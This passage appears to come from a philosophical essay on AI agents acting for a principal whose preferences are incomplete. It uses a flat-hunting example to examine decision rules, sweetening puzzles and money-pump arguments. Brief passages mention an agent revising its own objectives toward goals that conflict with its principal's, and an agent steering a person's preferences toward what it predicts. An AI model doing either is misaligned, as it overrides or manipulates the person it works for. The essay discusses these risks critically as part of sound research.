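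Wang also raises two theoretical objections. The first is that ordinary software has made choices for people for decades without recognising hard ones, and nobody complained, so it would be a double standard to condemn AI for the same inability. Wang concedes that this inability matters more in AI systems, which are often more general and less closely supervised. The second is that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons a person has, and no existing AI system responds to reasons. This seems less relevant to delegation, because the reasons that fail to settle the choice are the principal's. Designers can build an agent to stop when that happens, whether or not it responds to reasons itself.

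### The Resolution Problem

Wang argues that even an agent that recognised a hard choice could not resolve it, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Wang uses "resolve" in a demanding sense, to mean going from having no preference to having one through deliberation that changes the deliberator. In *An internalist approach to hard choices*, Wang (2024) explains why the deliberator has to change. If reasons depend on desires, someone facing a hard choice can have more reason for one option only by coming to desire it more.

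People can resolve a hard choice by reconsidering their priorities. An agent that tosses a coin or applies a formula selects an option, but the choice remains as hard as before. Some existing systems can modify their own reward functions to a limited extent, but they do so within frameworks that people designed for their own purposes. Wang considers this quite far from the way humans revise their ends.

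Wang sees three ways for an agent to handle a hard choice. It can hand the choice to a human, pick arbitrarily, or become autonomous enough to revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Self-revision would be worth considering where asking takes too long and picking seems inappropriate. It might also help with accountability, because randomising cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility. Wang admits that this matters only if some AI agents can be accountable, which most philosophers seem to doubt.

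One risk of letting an agent change its objectives is that it may come to pursue goals that conflict with ours. Resolving a hard choice requires only limited changes, but Wang thinks the line between limited and unlimited change may be very fine. People may also want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves, even if machines could make them. A system whose objectives shift would also be harder to interpret than present systems, which are already hard to interpret.

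Self-revision has a more basic problem when the one choosing is a delegate. When Sartre's student decides to fight, he changes himself and then lives with the decision. An agent that talks itself into preferring the centre changes only itself, and the renter still has no preference between the flats. If her sister fell in love with flat A while viewing it, nobody would think that this settled the matter for the renter. Accountability does not require self-revision either. Even if a coin determined the result, the agent's provider can answer for whether the agent had permission to pick and whether it overlooked a cheaper version of A.

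An agent would be more useful if it helped the principal with her own deliberation. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can help a person create the reasons that come with a commitment. Talking to a language model can start a process of reflection, somewhat like a conversation with a friend or a coach, and the resulting insight is the person's own. An agent could start this process by asking her about the flats instead of sending her two listings and waiting. But Villiger also repeats a warning that a recommender system can become more accurate by changing people's preferences until they match its predictions. An agent that slightly favours A could lead her to the answer it expects by the way it asks.

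### Weights, tie-breaks and deference

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no way of acting on incommensurable values is satisfactory. Pareto optimisation can rule out some options, but the system still has to choose among the rest. It can use an implicit weighting, but that brings back the common measure the values were supposed to lack. It can choose arbitrarily, but then it gives up its claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can defer to human judgement on each decision, which does not scale.

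The list looks complete, since it covers all five responses open to the flat-hunting agent. Using fixed weights is a form of weighting, picking arbitrarily is a tie-break, and asking a question or offering a choice set is deference. Using a default is either weighting or a tie-break, depending on the rule. It is less clear that all of these are as bad as Spizzirri suggests.

A weighting is objectionable when the agent hides it or treats it as correct. Spizzirri argues that there are no correct weights. An agent can fully accept this and still give location a weight of 0.55, provided it tells the principal about the weight and adds that 0.45 would have been equally defensible.

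Choosing arbitrarily between unranked options makes an agent misaligned only if alignment requires a unique answer to every choice. Suppose the principal prefers A+ to A but does not rank A+ against B. An agent that picks at random between A+ and B still never takes A when A+ is available. It follows the principal's preferences wherever they exist and chooses at random only where they don't.

Deference does not scale if the agent asks the principal about every option that survives Pareto optimisation, but the example of the (9, 5) flat and B showed that it can ask about far fewer. It needs to ask only about pairs of options she does not rank, and perhaps only the important ones. Spizzirri also objects that a person's answer is one more piece of behaviour, which might express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. That is a problem for an agent trying to infer the principal's values.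 But her answer "take B" is also an instruction, and she is entitled to rent B on a whim.

Spizzirri mainly criticises specifications that have stopped updating, and a principal who can revise a weight or withdraw a permission has not given her agent that kind of specification. *The Specification Trap* also uses a harder example than the flats: a content moderation system that balances free expression against safety for a great many people, none of whom can authorise a tie-break for the rest.

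### Human proxies

Medicine and law have long dealt with similar questions. When a patient can no longer decide about treatment, the standard of substituted judgement requires a relative or other proxy to decide as the patient would have. If nobody knows what she would have decided, the usual fallback is her best interests. The standard works well when the patient had a view. If she would never have ranked the two treatments, there may be no fact about which she would have chosen, and the proxy can only exclude what she would have rejected and take one of the others. But the proxy decides because the patient cannot, whereas a renter can usually answer a message, so the medical analogy supports picking only when the agent cannot reach her in time.

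The law of agency is closer to the case of the flats. In American law, roughly speaking, an agent has authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has said and what the agent knows. Suppose an assistant knows that his employer wants one of two flats by Friday and has no preference between them. He acts reasonably if he takes either, unless he knows that she insists on being consulted about where she lives. His authority depends on her wishes about the delegation, which can be definite even when she has no preference between the flats.

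### Whether a default is neutral

Having the agent follow a default rule does not avoid the problem, because every rule favours some options. Suppose the agent takes the flat with the shorter lease whenever the principal's values do not rank two flats. If central flats in her city tend to have shorter leases, she will usually end up in the centre, just as if someone had set the weight on location above 0.5.

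Halting to wait for human input is no more neutral, because it is also a default, and a harmful one when the human is slow to reply. Suppose the renter's present flat scores 5 for location and 5 for space, so it is worth 5 at any weight. A and B are each worth at least 5.6 at every weight she accepts. If the agent stops whenever it cannot rank two flats, and gets no reply before both are gone, it leaves her in a flat she likes less than either.

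Even a random pick depends on how the agent counts the options. Suppose the agent is choosing among three nearly identical flats in one central building and a fourth flat outside the centre. The principal has a three in four chance of living centrally if the agent gives every listing the same chance, but a one in two chance if it treats the three similar flats as a single option. Neither method is neutral, so the best defence of any default is that the principal knew how it worked and accepted it.

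### Permission in advance

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that anyone can settle a robot's hard choices in advance. If designers program it always to take one option over another, it no longer treats the choice as hard. It is also unclear whether designers have the authority to commit anyone. They can influence what happens, but so can someone who builds a faulty voting machine, without exercising the voters' power to decide. Users are in a better position because the commitments are theirs. But new cases of incommensurability can arise that their settings don't cover, and hard choices are particular choices that come up as life goes on. Laitinen and Sahlgren think the user would need to control the robot in real time to make a hard choice herself. For example, a delivery robot could stop and phone her.

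In the flat example, new cases can appear even after the principal states a preference. Suppose she tells her agent only that she prefers A to B. This rules out every weight below 0.5 and leaves the range from 0.5 to 0.6. If B's landlord then takes 20 euros off the rent, A beats B only at weights above 0.525, so the agent again cannot rank the two flats. An exact weight would prevent this for location and space, but not for a garden, to which she has given no weight.

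These are objections to committing in advance. Permission to pick is weaker, because it only authorises the agent to take one of the flats, without claiming that either is better or giving the principal a reason to prefer one. She can grant it with her ordinary power to tell an assistant what to do, and a general permission covers the cheaper B without further instruction. Laitinen and Sahlgren themselves end by asking whether a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough, flip a coin and move on, an idea they think deserves a closer look.

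Permission also answers much of the autonomy objection. The parents in Chang's example never asked for permission, and a principal who has given it can withdraw it. This answer is weaker when the permission is very broad. Someone who tells an agent to pick whenever she has no preference may find after some years that it has chosen her neighbourhood, her gym and most of her holidays, which is close to what Chang fears. She can reduce this risk by limiting the permission, for example to leases of up to a year, or by asking for a monthly list of the agent's picks.

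Such a permission also depends on the agent recognising when she has no preference. Suppose her exact weight is 0.45, but the agent knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and mistakes its own uncertainty for a lack of preference on her part. She prefers B by 6.2 to 5.8, but the coin gives her A half the time. When it does, she loses 0.4, which is worth 40 euros a month at the rate used for A's discount. The most she can lose this way is the equivalent of 80 euros a month, which happens if her weight is 0.4 or 0.6 and she gets the wrong flat. She can decide in advance whether to accept that risk to avoid being asked.

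## Decision theory without complete preferences: rules for choosing

A principal who lets her agent pick among flats she does not rank still has to say which flats it may pick from. This is easy if only A and B are available. Now suppose a third flat, C, becomes available, which is fairly central and fairly big, scoring 5.8 on each. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases, and these differ on whether the agent may pick C.

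### From one utility function to many

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built the standard theory around lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, including completeness, a single utility function represents them, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid was appropriate (*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, 2021). The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness implausible even as a requirement of rationality.

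No single utility function represents the renter's preferences, because it would imply either a preference between A and B or indifference, and she has neither.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory. It still has utility functions that give a higher value to whichever option the person prefers, but a higher value doesn't always mean that she prefers the option. For example, a function that puts a weight of 0.55 on location gives A+ a higher value than A, which matches her preference, but it also gives A a higher value than B, where she has no preference. You can't tell from the function alone which of the two comparisons reflects a preference. In a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the theorems as stated, but showed that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

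Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a whole set of utility functions, U, and then the agreement runs both ways:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value. If x and y are lotteries, the values are expected utilities. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Dubra and colleagues prove that one exists if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of flats meets the second condition. Under independence, one of those axioms and one that matters later, if someone likes one lottery at least as much as another, mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportions does not change that.

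For the renter, U contains one function for each weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and each function gives a flat its weighted total. The functions for 0.4 and 0.6 would together be enough to represent the same preferences, because a flat's total is linear in the weight. If one flat scores at least as high as another at both 0.4 and 0.6, it also does so at every weight in between.

The representation describes her preferences, including the gaps. It does not tell her agent what to choose when the functions disagree.

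### Four rules and a compromise flat

| Flat | Scores | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| B | (4, 8) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| C | (5.8, 5.8) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Flat A beats C at weights above 0.45, where 4 + 4w is above 5.8. Flat B beats C at weights below 0.55, where 8 − 4w is above 5.8.

Under maximality, the agent rejects an option only if some single alternative beats it at every accepted weight. The remaining options are called undominated. Here all three flats remain, because the ranking of each pair reverses within the accepted range, at 0.5 for A and B, 0.45 for A and C, and 0.55 for B and C. Maximality assumes nothing about the principal beyond her preferences between pairs, so the agent can defend C against A with a weight of 0.42 and against B with a weight of 0.58. Changing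 the weight to defend the same flat is strange, though a principal who thinks no single weight is correct may not mind.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best at some accepted weight. A is best from 0.5 to 0.6 and B is best from 0.4 to 0.5. C would be best only at a weight both below 0.45 and above 0.55, which is impossible, so the agent rejects it. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) gives a dessert menu with the same structure. Apple pie is the most delicious and the least healthy, a bowl of blueberries is the reverse, and a cantaloupe cake is slightly healthier than the pie and slightly more delicious than the blueberries. You might not rank the cake against either of the others, yet also accept no way of combining health and taste that puts it first.

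E-admissibility assumes that the principal wants her agent to judge all the flats by the same one of her standards. It also requires the agent to have more information about her than her preferences. Suppose a flat D scores (6.2, 6.2). It is best at a weight of 0.5, but B beats it at 0.4 and A beats it at 0.6. An agent that stores every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps D, while one that stores only 0.4 and 0.6 rejects it, although both sets of weights represent the same preferences between flats. If she likes balance for its own sake, the set should also include functions that reward it, and C might come first on one of those after all.

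Maximin compares the options by their worst cases. The lowest totals are 5.6 for A, 5.6 for B and 5.8 for C, so the agent takes C. The rule makes sense if one weight is correct and the agent does not know which, because C limits the damage from a wrong guess. It makes less sense for a principal who accepts the whole range of weights, since no single weight can turn out to be correct.

Maximin also assumes that totals at different weights are comparable, which a multi-utility representation does not guarantee. If we consider only the two end weights and subtract 1 from every total at 0.6, none of her preferences change, because all three flats lose the same amount. But the lowest totals are now 5.4 for A, 4.6 for B and 4.8 for C, and maximin picks A. To get a stable answer, the agent has to assume that a point at one weight means as much as a point at another.

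Another drawback of maximin is that it gives each flat a single number, which makes the preferences complete again. An agent using it would always choose A+, whose lowest total is 5.8, over B.

The last rule depends on the status quo. The economist Truman Bewley suggested that people keep what they have unless an alternative is better on every function in the set. He was writing about people with a range of probabilities, but the rule works the same way with a range of weights. Suppose the principal already lives in C. A is worse than C at weights below 0.45 and B is worse than C at weights above 0.55, so the agent leaves her where she is. If she lived in A or B, the agent would leave her there too. This inertia rule assumes that she is content to keep the status quo whenever her values don't settle the choice. The rent cut needed to move her to A also depends on where she lives. It would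 have to be more than 20 euros if she lived in C, and more than 80 if she lived in B.

The discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar rule, the "myopic veto rule", under which an agent turns down a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the offer below its current option. Neither rule helps when the agent can't keep its current option, as with a tenant whose lease is about to end.

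E-admissibility seems the most defensible of the four rules for an agent that has to pick a flat and justify the choice afterwards. The agent can name a weight the principal accepts and show that the flat it picked was the best at that weight. It can do this for A and B, but not for C.

### Tossing a coin instead of compromising

Another argument against C applies if the agent may toss a coin between A and B. The toss has an expected total of ½(4 + 4w) + ½(8 − 4w) = 6, whatever the weight w, while C is always worth 5.8. Even maximality therefore rejects C once the toss counts as an option.

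So the principal prefers the toss to C, although she prefers neither of the toss's possible results to C. This violates Negative Dominance, a principle discussed in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Under this principle, anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue against the principle with a choice between two job offers. The first pays 160,000 dollars a year with 35 days of holiday. The second is a mystery package, with an even chance of 100,000 dollars and 55 days or 200,000 dollars and 5 days. The mystery package averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days, so if you value money and holidays linearly, you will prefer the first offer. But you might not prefer the first offer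 to a guaranteed 100,000 dollars and 55 days, or to a guaranteed 200,000 dollars and 5 days.

The argument depends on valuing location and space linearly. The toss averages 6 for each, but she will live in only one of the two flats. If she would hate a location that scores only 4, an extra point is worth more to her at the bottom of the scale than at the top, and C may be the better choice.

### A hidden choice with a small bonus

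In the coin toss above, chance decides which flat she gets. In a puzzle from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010), you make the choice, but chance keeps you from knowing which item you are choosing. You have no preference between two items, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. A coin toss decides which item goes into which of two opaque boxes. You don't see the result, but you see a dollar go into the right-hand box. You may take one box. Are you allowed to take the left one?

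The flat-hunting agent could face the same choice with two sealed offers, one for flat A and one for flat B. A fair coin toss determined which flat is in which offer, and the right-hand offer comes with 20 euros off the rent. B+ is flat B with that discount, worth 8.2 − 4w.

| The agent accepts | If A is on the right | If B is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The right-hand offer | A+ | B+ |
| The left-hand offer | B | A |

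The right-hand offer has an expected total of ½(4.2 + 4w) + ½(8.2 − 4w) = 6.2, and the left-hand offer has 6, so the right-hand offer is ahead by 0.2 at every weight. But if the agent could look inside, it would find either A+ against B or B+ against A, and the principal does not rank the two options in either pair.

Hare describes two ways of extending decision theory to such cases. Under prospectism, an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent way of filling the gaps in your preferences. This is essentially E-admissibility applied to gambles, and it requires you to accept the right-hand offer. Under deferentialism, you may go by the preferences of your better-informed self, so you may accept either offer. Hare leans towards prospectism. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates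 deferentialism with a rescue. If you would have no preference between saving one person in 3 hours and another in 2.5 hours, you may still have no preference when you don't know who is where.

### Why the agent should take the discount

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe and reject two arguments that Hare gives for taking the bonus.

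One argument is about reasons. The agent knows that the right-hand offer is 20 euros cheaper, and any reason it has to take the left-hand offer applies equally to the right-hand one. For example, either could be the central flat. Doody adds that someone who leaves the bonus behind can't give a satisfying explanation for doing so. This matters more for a delegate, because its principal may well ask for one.

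The other argument uses a simpler game with a single opaque box. A coin toss determines whether the box contains A or B, and you can take it with or without a dollar. Obviously, you should take the dollar. In both games, you choose between an even chance of A+ or B+ and an even chance of A or B. If only the chances of the outcomes matter, you should take the dollar in both.

Anyone who accepts the axioms behind the multi-utility representation has to agree. By independence, replacing A with A+ in an even lottery between A and B improves the lottery, and replacing B with B+ improves it again. The result is the right-hand offer. But the dispute is about whether two gambles with the same chances are equivalent, and a theory of preferences over lotteries already assumes that they are. Francis and Gustafsson therefore argue instead from transitivity, the sure-thing principle (roughly, that you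 may ignore any circumstances in which two gambles have the same result) and the claim that reasoning from chances is sound at least where nothing is incomparable.

They also go through the considerations one at a time. Someone might choose between being a lawyer and a poet by weighing pay against fulfilment. If a coin flip determines which career is behind which of two closed doors, the doors offer equal prospects of fulfilment, and adding a one-dollar raise behind one makes that door better on pay. For the renter, each sealed offer has an even chance of the better location and an even chance of the extra space, so only the rent distinguishes them.

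### Why either offer may be acceptable

Bales and colleagues start from dominance reasoning. They call an action competitive if, however the world turns out, its consequences are no worse than those of any alternative, and they hold that competitive actions are always permissible. They consider only cases where your choice does not affect how the world turns out. Without that restriction, the rule would permit you to stay out of a shelter during an air raid, because whether you die or survive, you would rather not have spent the night there. Whichever way the coin fell, the principal does not prefer the contents of the right-hand offer to those of the left-hand one, so the agent may accept the left-hand offer.

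But in the one-box game, taking the dollar gives you a better outcome whichever way the coin landed. Bales and colleagues think this is why taking it is required, and that prospectism is wrong to treat the two games alike.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same verdict. In her example, you want to give money to either a meals programme or an arts programme, which are on a par. One office is east and the other west, but you have forgotten which is which. You then see a man walking east with a heavy suitcase, and you could give him a lift. Driving east has the higher expected value on every way of valuing the outcomes. But you also know that it will not lead to a better outcome than driving west, because the lift is too small a benefit to make one outcome better than the other. Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only as a guide to actual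 value, so you are not required to choose the option with higher expected value when you know its outcome will be no better. She adds that the puzzle remains even if parity is explained as vagueness about which outcome is better. It would then be definite that you ought to drive east, although you are certain that neither outcome is definitely better.

Schoenfield's reply to the argument from reasons is less convincing. She suggests that your reason for driving west could be to help whichever programme is in the west, which is no reason to drive east. But you have an exactly similar reason to drive east, and the lift is still a reason with no counterpart on the other side.

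Bales and colleagues have a better reply. Suppose your house burns down and a charity offers you a choice of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss decides which is which. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box and both boxes also contain a suit. The right-hand box contains an extra dollar however the coin landed. You would much rather have the casual voucher plus a suit than any other outcome, and only the left-hand box can give you that. Yet each box has an even chance of containing either voucher and an even chance of containing a suit, so counting these reasons separately leaves the dollar as the only difference and wrongly favours the right-hand box.

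The clothes case shows that goods can be worth more in combination, but prospectism gives the right answer in that case. If every utility function assigns a much higher utility to the casual voucher plus a suit, the left-hand box has the higher expected utility. In the two-flats case, the discount does not combine with anything, so the objection is weaker there.

Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism makes the bonus compulsory only when the chances are perfectly balanced. If a die puts A on the right with a probability of one in six, prospectism permits either box. For the renter, the chances do not have to be perfectly balanced. When A is on the right with probability p, the right-hand offer leads by 0.2 + (8w − 4)(2p − 1). This is positive at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as long as p is between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range the agent has a fairly good idea which flat is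 which, so its choice is more like an open one between A and B, and it is not surprising that the discount no longer decides it.

### Paying for the better chance

Doody defends prospectism against these arguments and then offers a different one. Parity is not indifference, so a rule for options that are at least as good in every case may not hold for options that are merely no worse. Not every standard theory respects Schoenfield's principle, either. Evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the act that would be the best news, sometimes recommends an act that they know will bring them less money than the alternative.

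Doody's own objection becomes clear if the discount has a price. Suppose the agent has two options:

- It can pay 2 euros a month for the right-hand offer, which leaves a discount of 18 euros.
- It can roll a die. If the die shows a one, it gets the left-hand offer. Otherwise it gets the right-hand offer, with the full 20 euros off.

Paying has an expected total of 6.18 at every weight, while rolling has an expected total of 6 + ⅚ × 0.2, or about 6.17. Prospectism therefore requires the agent to pay, as it would for any fee below a sixth of the discount. But five times out of six, rolling gets the principal the same flat for 2 euros less. The sixth time, it gets her the other flat, which she does not rank against the one she would have had. Rolling therefore cannot turn out worse and will probably turn out better, so Doody concludes that it must at least be permissible. This is harder for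 a prospectist to answer than the original puzzle, because here the agent has a reason for rolling.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that the same reasoning would make rolling obligatory, and that this causes problems. An example involves three gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

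In state 1, G1 gives A+ where G2 gives A. In the other two states, she does not rank the results. If "sometimes better and never worse" is enough for a preference, she has to prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, she has to prefer G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. Her preferences then form a cycle, although all three gambles offer the same three flats with the same probabilities.

Doody claims only that choosing such an option is permissible, and accepts that this reason alone never makes it compulsory. Francis and Gustafsson doubt that the reasons for the permission can support it without also supporting an obligation. Their table shows how unreliable state-by-state comparisons become when some outcomes are unranked, though it does not refute the permission itself.

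### Doing what the principal would want if she were informed

People often tell a delegate to do what they would want if they knew all the facts. Following this instruction literally can be dangerous even when preferences are complete. Schoenfield retells a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson about a sick child and three pills. Pill A cures the child but will probably cause a mild headache. Of pills B and C, one cures the child with no side effects and the other kills him, and you don't know which is which. A fully informed parent would never choose pill A, but you clearly should, because choosing B or C could kill the child.

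Deferentialists make the narrower claim that the agent should adopt the informed principal's lack of preference, rather than guess what she would choose. Francis and Gustafsson show that this does not work in general either. Suppose both sealed offers are for flat A, and a coin has decided which of them has the discount. An informed principal would not be indifferent between the offers, because she would want the cheaper one. But the agent should be indifferent, since each offer is equally likely to have the discount. If the agent should not copy her lack of indifference here, we need a further argument for copying her lack of preference between A+ and B. Hare similarly concludes, from cases in which nothing settles what would have happened if you had acted differently, that what you have most reason to do can differ from what a fully informed and benevolent observer would want.

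A better instruction is to do what the principal would want the agent to do, given what the agent knows. Under this instruction, the agent gives the child pill A. With the sealed offers, it asks which gamble the principal would choose, and most people would probably take the cheaper one. A principal who agrees with Schoenfield could answer that she doesn't care, but then she can't object if her agent takes the discount, because everyone in this debate agrees that it may. Always taking the discount would be a mistake with open offers, because an agent that can see A+ and B and always lets the 20 euros decide is treating her as indifferent between A and B.

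Repetition strengthens the case for the discount. Suppose the agent books hotels for her and meets the same sealed choice a hundred times, with a new coin toss each time, and that the totals simply add up. Always accepting the discounted offer gains 20 points in discounts. The coin tosses can cancel this gain at some weight she accepts only if the right-hand offer is the central hotel fewer than 38 times or more than 62 times. So with a probability of about 99%, she ends up better off at every weight she accepts. Schoenfield's principle applies when you know that neither choice will bring about more value. That is true of each booking taken separately but not of the hundred together, so the principle does not count against the discount here.

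## Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences

An agent that makes several choices in a row can lose money even though each choice is acceptable by itself. Broome's example of the Monday and Tuesday choices had this form, and a broker could arrange it deliberately. The agent has reserved A+, swaps it for flat B, and the next day swaps B for flat A at the full rent. The principal does not rank the flats in either swap, but she ends up paying 20 euros a month more for the same flat.

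A series of trades like this is a money pump. The best-known money pumps work against people with cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean offers three swaps in a row, each for a contract the professor prefers, and charges 20 dollars for each. The professor ends up with the original contract and 60 dollars poorer, and would accept the next offer too.

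The renter is in a better position because her preferences permit the loss without forcing it. Her agent could have kept A+ on the first day or B on the second. If it tosses a fair coin to decide each swap, it ends up with the more expensive A only a quarter of the time. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and concedes that it is a poor way to make money, since the broker may end up having only swapped B for A+.

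### From a permitted loss to a forced one

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that rational preferences must be complete. He assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance, because losing to someone who knows more does not show that the agent is irrational. His argument begins with the two swaps above.

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free (the Principle of Unexploitability). Accepting both swaps is therefore irrational.
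2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the beliefs and preferences behind it are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational (the Principle of Rational Decomposition).
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on (Decision-Tree Separability). Once the agent holds B, it can no longer get A+, and the principal does not rank A and B. Swapping B for A is therefore not irrational, so the mistake must have been to give up A+.
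4. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what you in fact do later (the Principle of Future-Choice Independence). Giving up A+ is therefore irrational even if the agent goes on to keep B.

Under the resulting principle of precaution, an agent should not give up an option if it might later settle for a worse version and cannot end up with anything the principal prefers to the original. An agent that follows this principle keeps A+, so the broker gets nothing.

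Gustafsson then builds a pump that exploits this caution. The agent has A+ and knows that the broker will make up to four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat A with only 10 euros off | The broker makes offer 2 |
| 2 | Flat A at the full rent | The broker makes offer 3 |
| 3 | Flat B | The broker makes offer 4 |
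| 4 | Flat B for 20 euros extra | The agent keeps A+ |

The agent works backwards from the end.

- **Offer 4:** The principal does not rank A+ against B at 20 euros extra, so the agent might take either.
- **Offer 3:** Accepting secures B. Refusing might lead to the same flat for 20 euros more and cannot lead to anything she prefers to B. Precaution requires the agent to accept.
- **Offer 2:** The agent is therefore choosing between A at the full rent and B. She does not rank them, so it might take either.
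- **Offer 1:** Accepting secures A with 10 euros off. Refusing might lead to A at the full rent and cannot lead to anything she prefers. Precaution again requires the agent to accept.

The agent gives up 10 euros a month, although it could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers. This time, an agent that follows the principles cannot avoid the loss. Gustafsson adds that a longer series of the same kind could make the first payment ruinous.

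Gustafsson makes two further assumptions. The first is that if two options remain unranked when one is made slightly worse, they also remain unranked when the other is made worse by some small amount. This is true of the flats. The second, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that if your preferences would force you to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He therefore does not need to claim that anyone will ever meet this broker.

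The strangest step is at offer 3. The agent takes B for fear that it would otherwise accept the more expensive B, even though it could simply decide not to. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break later ties, and replies that the case for precaution does not depend on what the agent expects to do. A tie-breaking rule would block the argument only if it were irrational to violate the rule when the time came, and Decision-Tree Separability excludes that. Anyone who finds the precaution absurd therefore has a reason to doubt separability.

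Gustafsson does not think completeness is hard to achieve, because it requires only a procedure for ranking any two options, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing the sums. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.55 has such a procedure. But the argument is about the chooser's own preferences, and here the agent is acting on the renter's preferences. If Gustafsson is right, the renter has a reason to make up her mind, but the argument does not establish which weight she should adopt or give her agent evidence that she already has one.

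### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that people can adopt a plan and carry it out even if they would later choose differently without it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes this resolute choice as cooperation between a person's present self and her future selves, and asks whether people are psychologically capable of it. An agent that plans at the start to end up with either A+ or B, and follows that plan, avoids the loss.

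Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all. Several fail because they require someone with cyclic preferences to turn down a swap she wants. If she acts against her preference, she is irrational at that moment. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, the original preferences still look defective. The plan might be supposed to make her unable to deviate, but ordinary people seem able to abandon a plan at any time.

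The renter's agent needs only what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, which is to follow the plan unless one prefers to deviate. Once the agent holds B, following the plan means keeping B, and the principal does not prefer A to B. Gustafsson grants that this does not require choosing against a preference. He objects that deviating would not be irrational either, because the plan was meant to avoid losing A+, which is already gone.

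This objection matters less to someone designing an agent. The Conservative Approach conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if the approach is taken as a requirement of rationality. A designer can instead build it in as a habit of choosing one permissible option over another, which prevents the loss and is consistent with everything Gustafsson says about the second swap.

A designer can also make deviation impossible, for instance by having the booking software reject certain swaps. Gustafsson would say that this adds an option to the original problem, and that in some possible cases that option would cost too much. This is a fair point about what rationality requires in every possible situation, but it need not worry a designer who can add the check for almost nothing.

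### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, criticises the common claim in AI safety that theorems show that any agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Thornley finds that none of the theorems people cite shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, makes no reference to losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they rest on assumptions that one can reject. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility depend on completeness, so much of the money-pump case for expected utility depends on the pump against incomplete preferences.

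Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one turned down earlier. An agent that has traded A+ for B will refuse to trade B for A, because the principal prefers A+ to A. The policy still allows the agent to keep A+ or take B at the first choice.

The policy also never makes the agent take a less preferred option over a more preferred one. Suppose it excludes A because the agent turned down A+. If the principal likes a flat less than A, then by transitivity she also likes it less than A+, so the policy excludes that flat too. The policy could still exclude every option, but an agent that knows all the offers in advance and works backwards can avoid this, because it would not give up A+ unless it could still reach something no worse.

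An agent looking for a flat does not know all the offers in advance. Suppose it gives up A+ for B, B's landlord withdraws, and the only alternatives left are A and the principal's present flat, which scores 5 on both counts. The principal likes both less than A+, so the policy excludes both. The obvious repair is to ignore the policy when it excludes every option and take the best of what remains, here A. The 20 euros are then lost through bad luck, which an agent with complete preferences could suffer too.

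*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes a similar idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now, using a slightly stricter form of maximality, and drops any plan that was worse than another at an earlier point. It may choose any of the rest. The agent never acts against its preferences, because it uses the past only to choose among plans that are already acceptable.

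Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds whether the agent picks a good plan and reconsiders it at each step, or predicts its own later choices by working backwards. It extends to uncertain events, although for the first kind of agent the probability of each event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen also shows that an agent that works backwards using the stricter form of maximality without the tie-break can still miss a sure gain.

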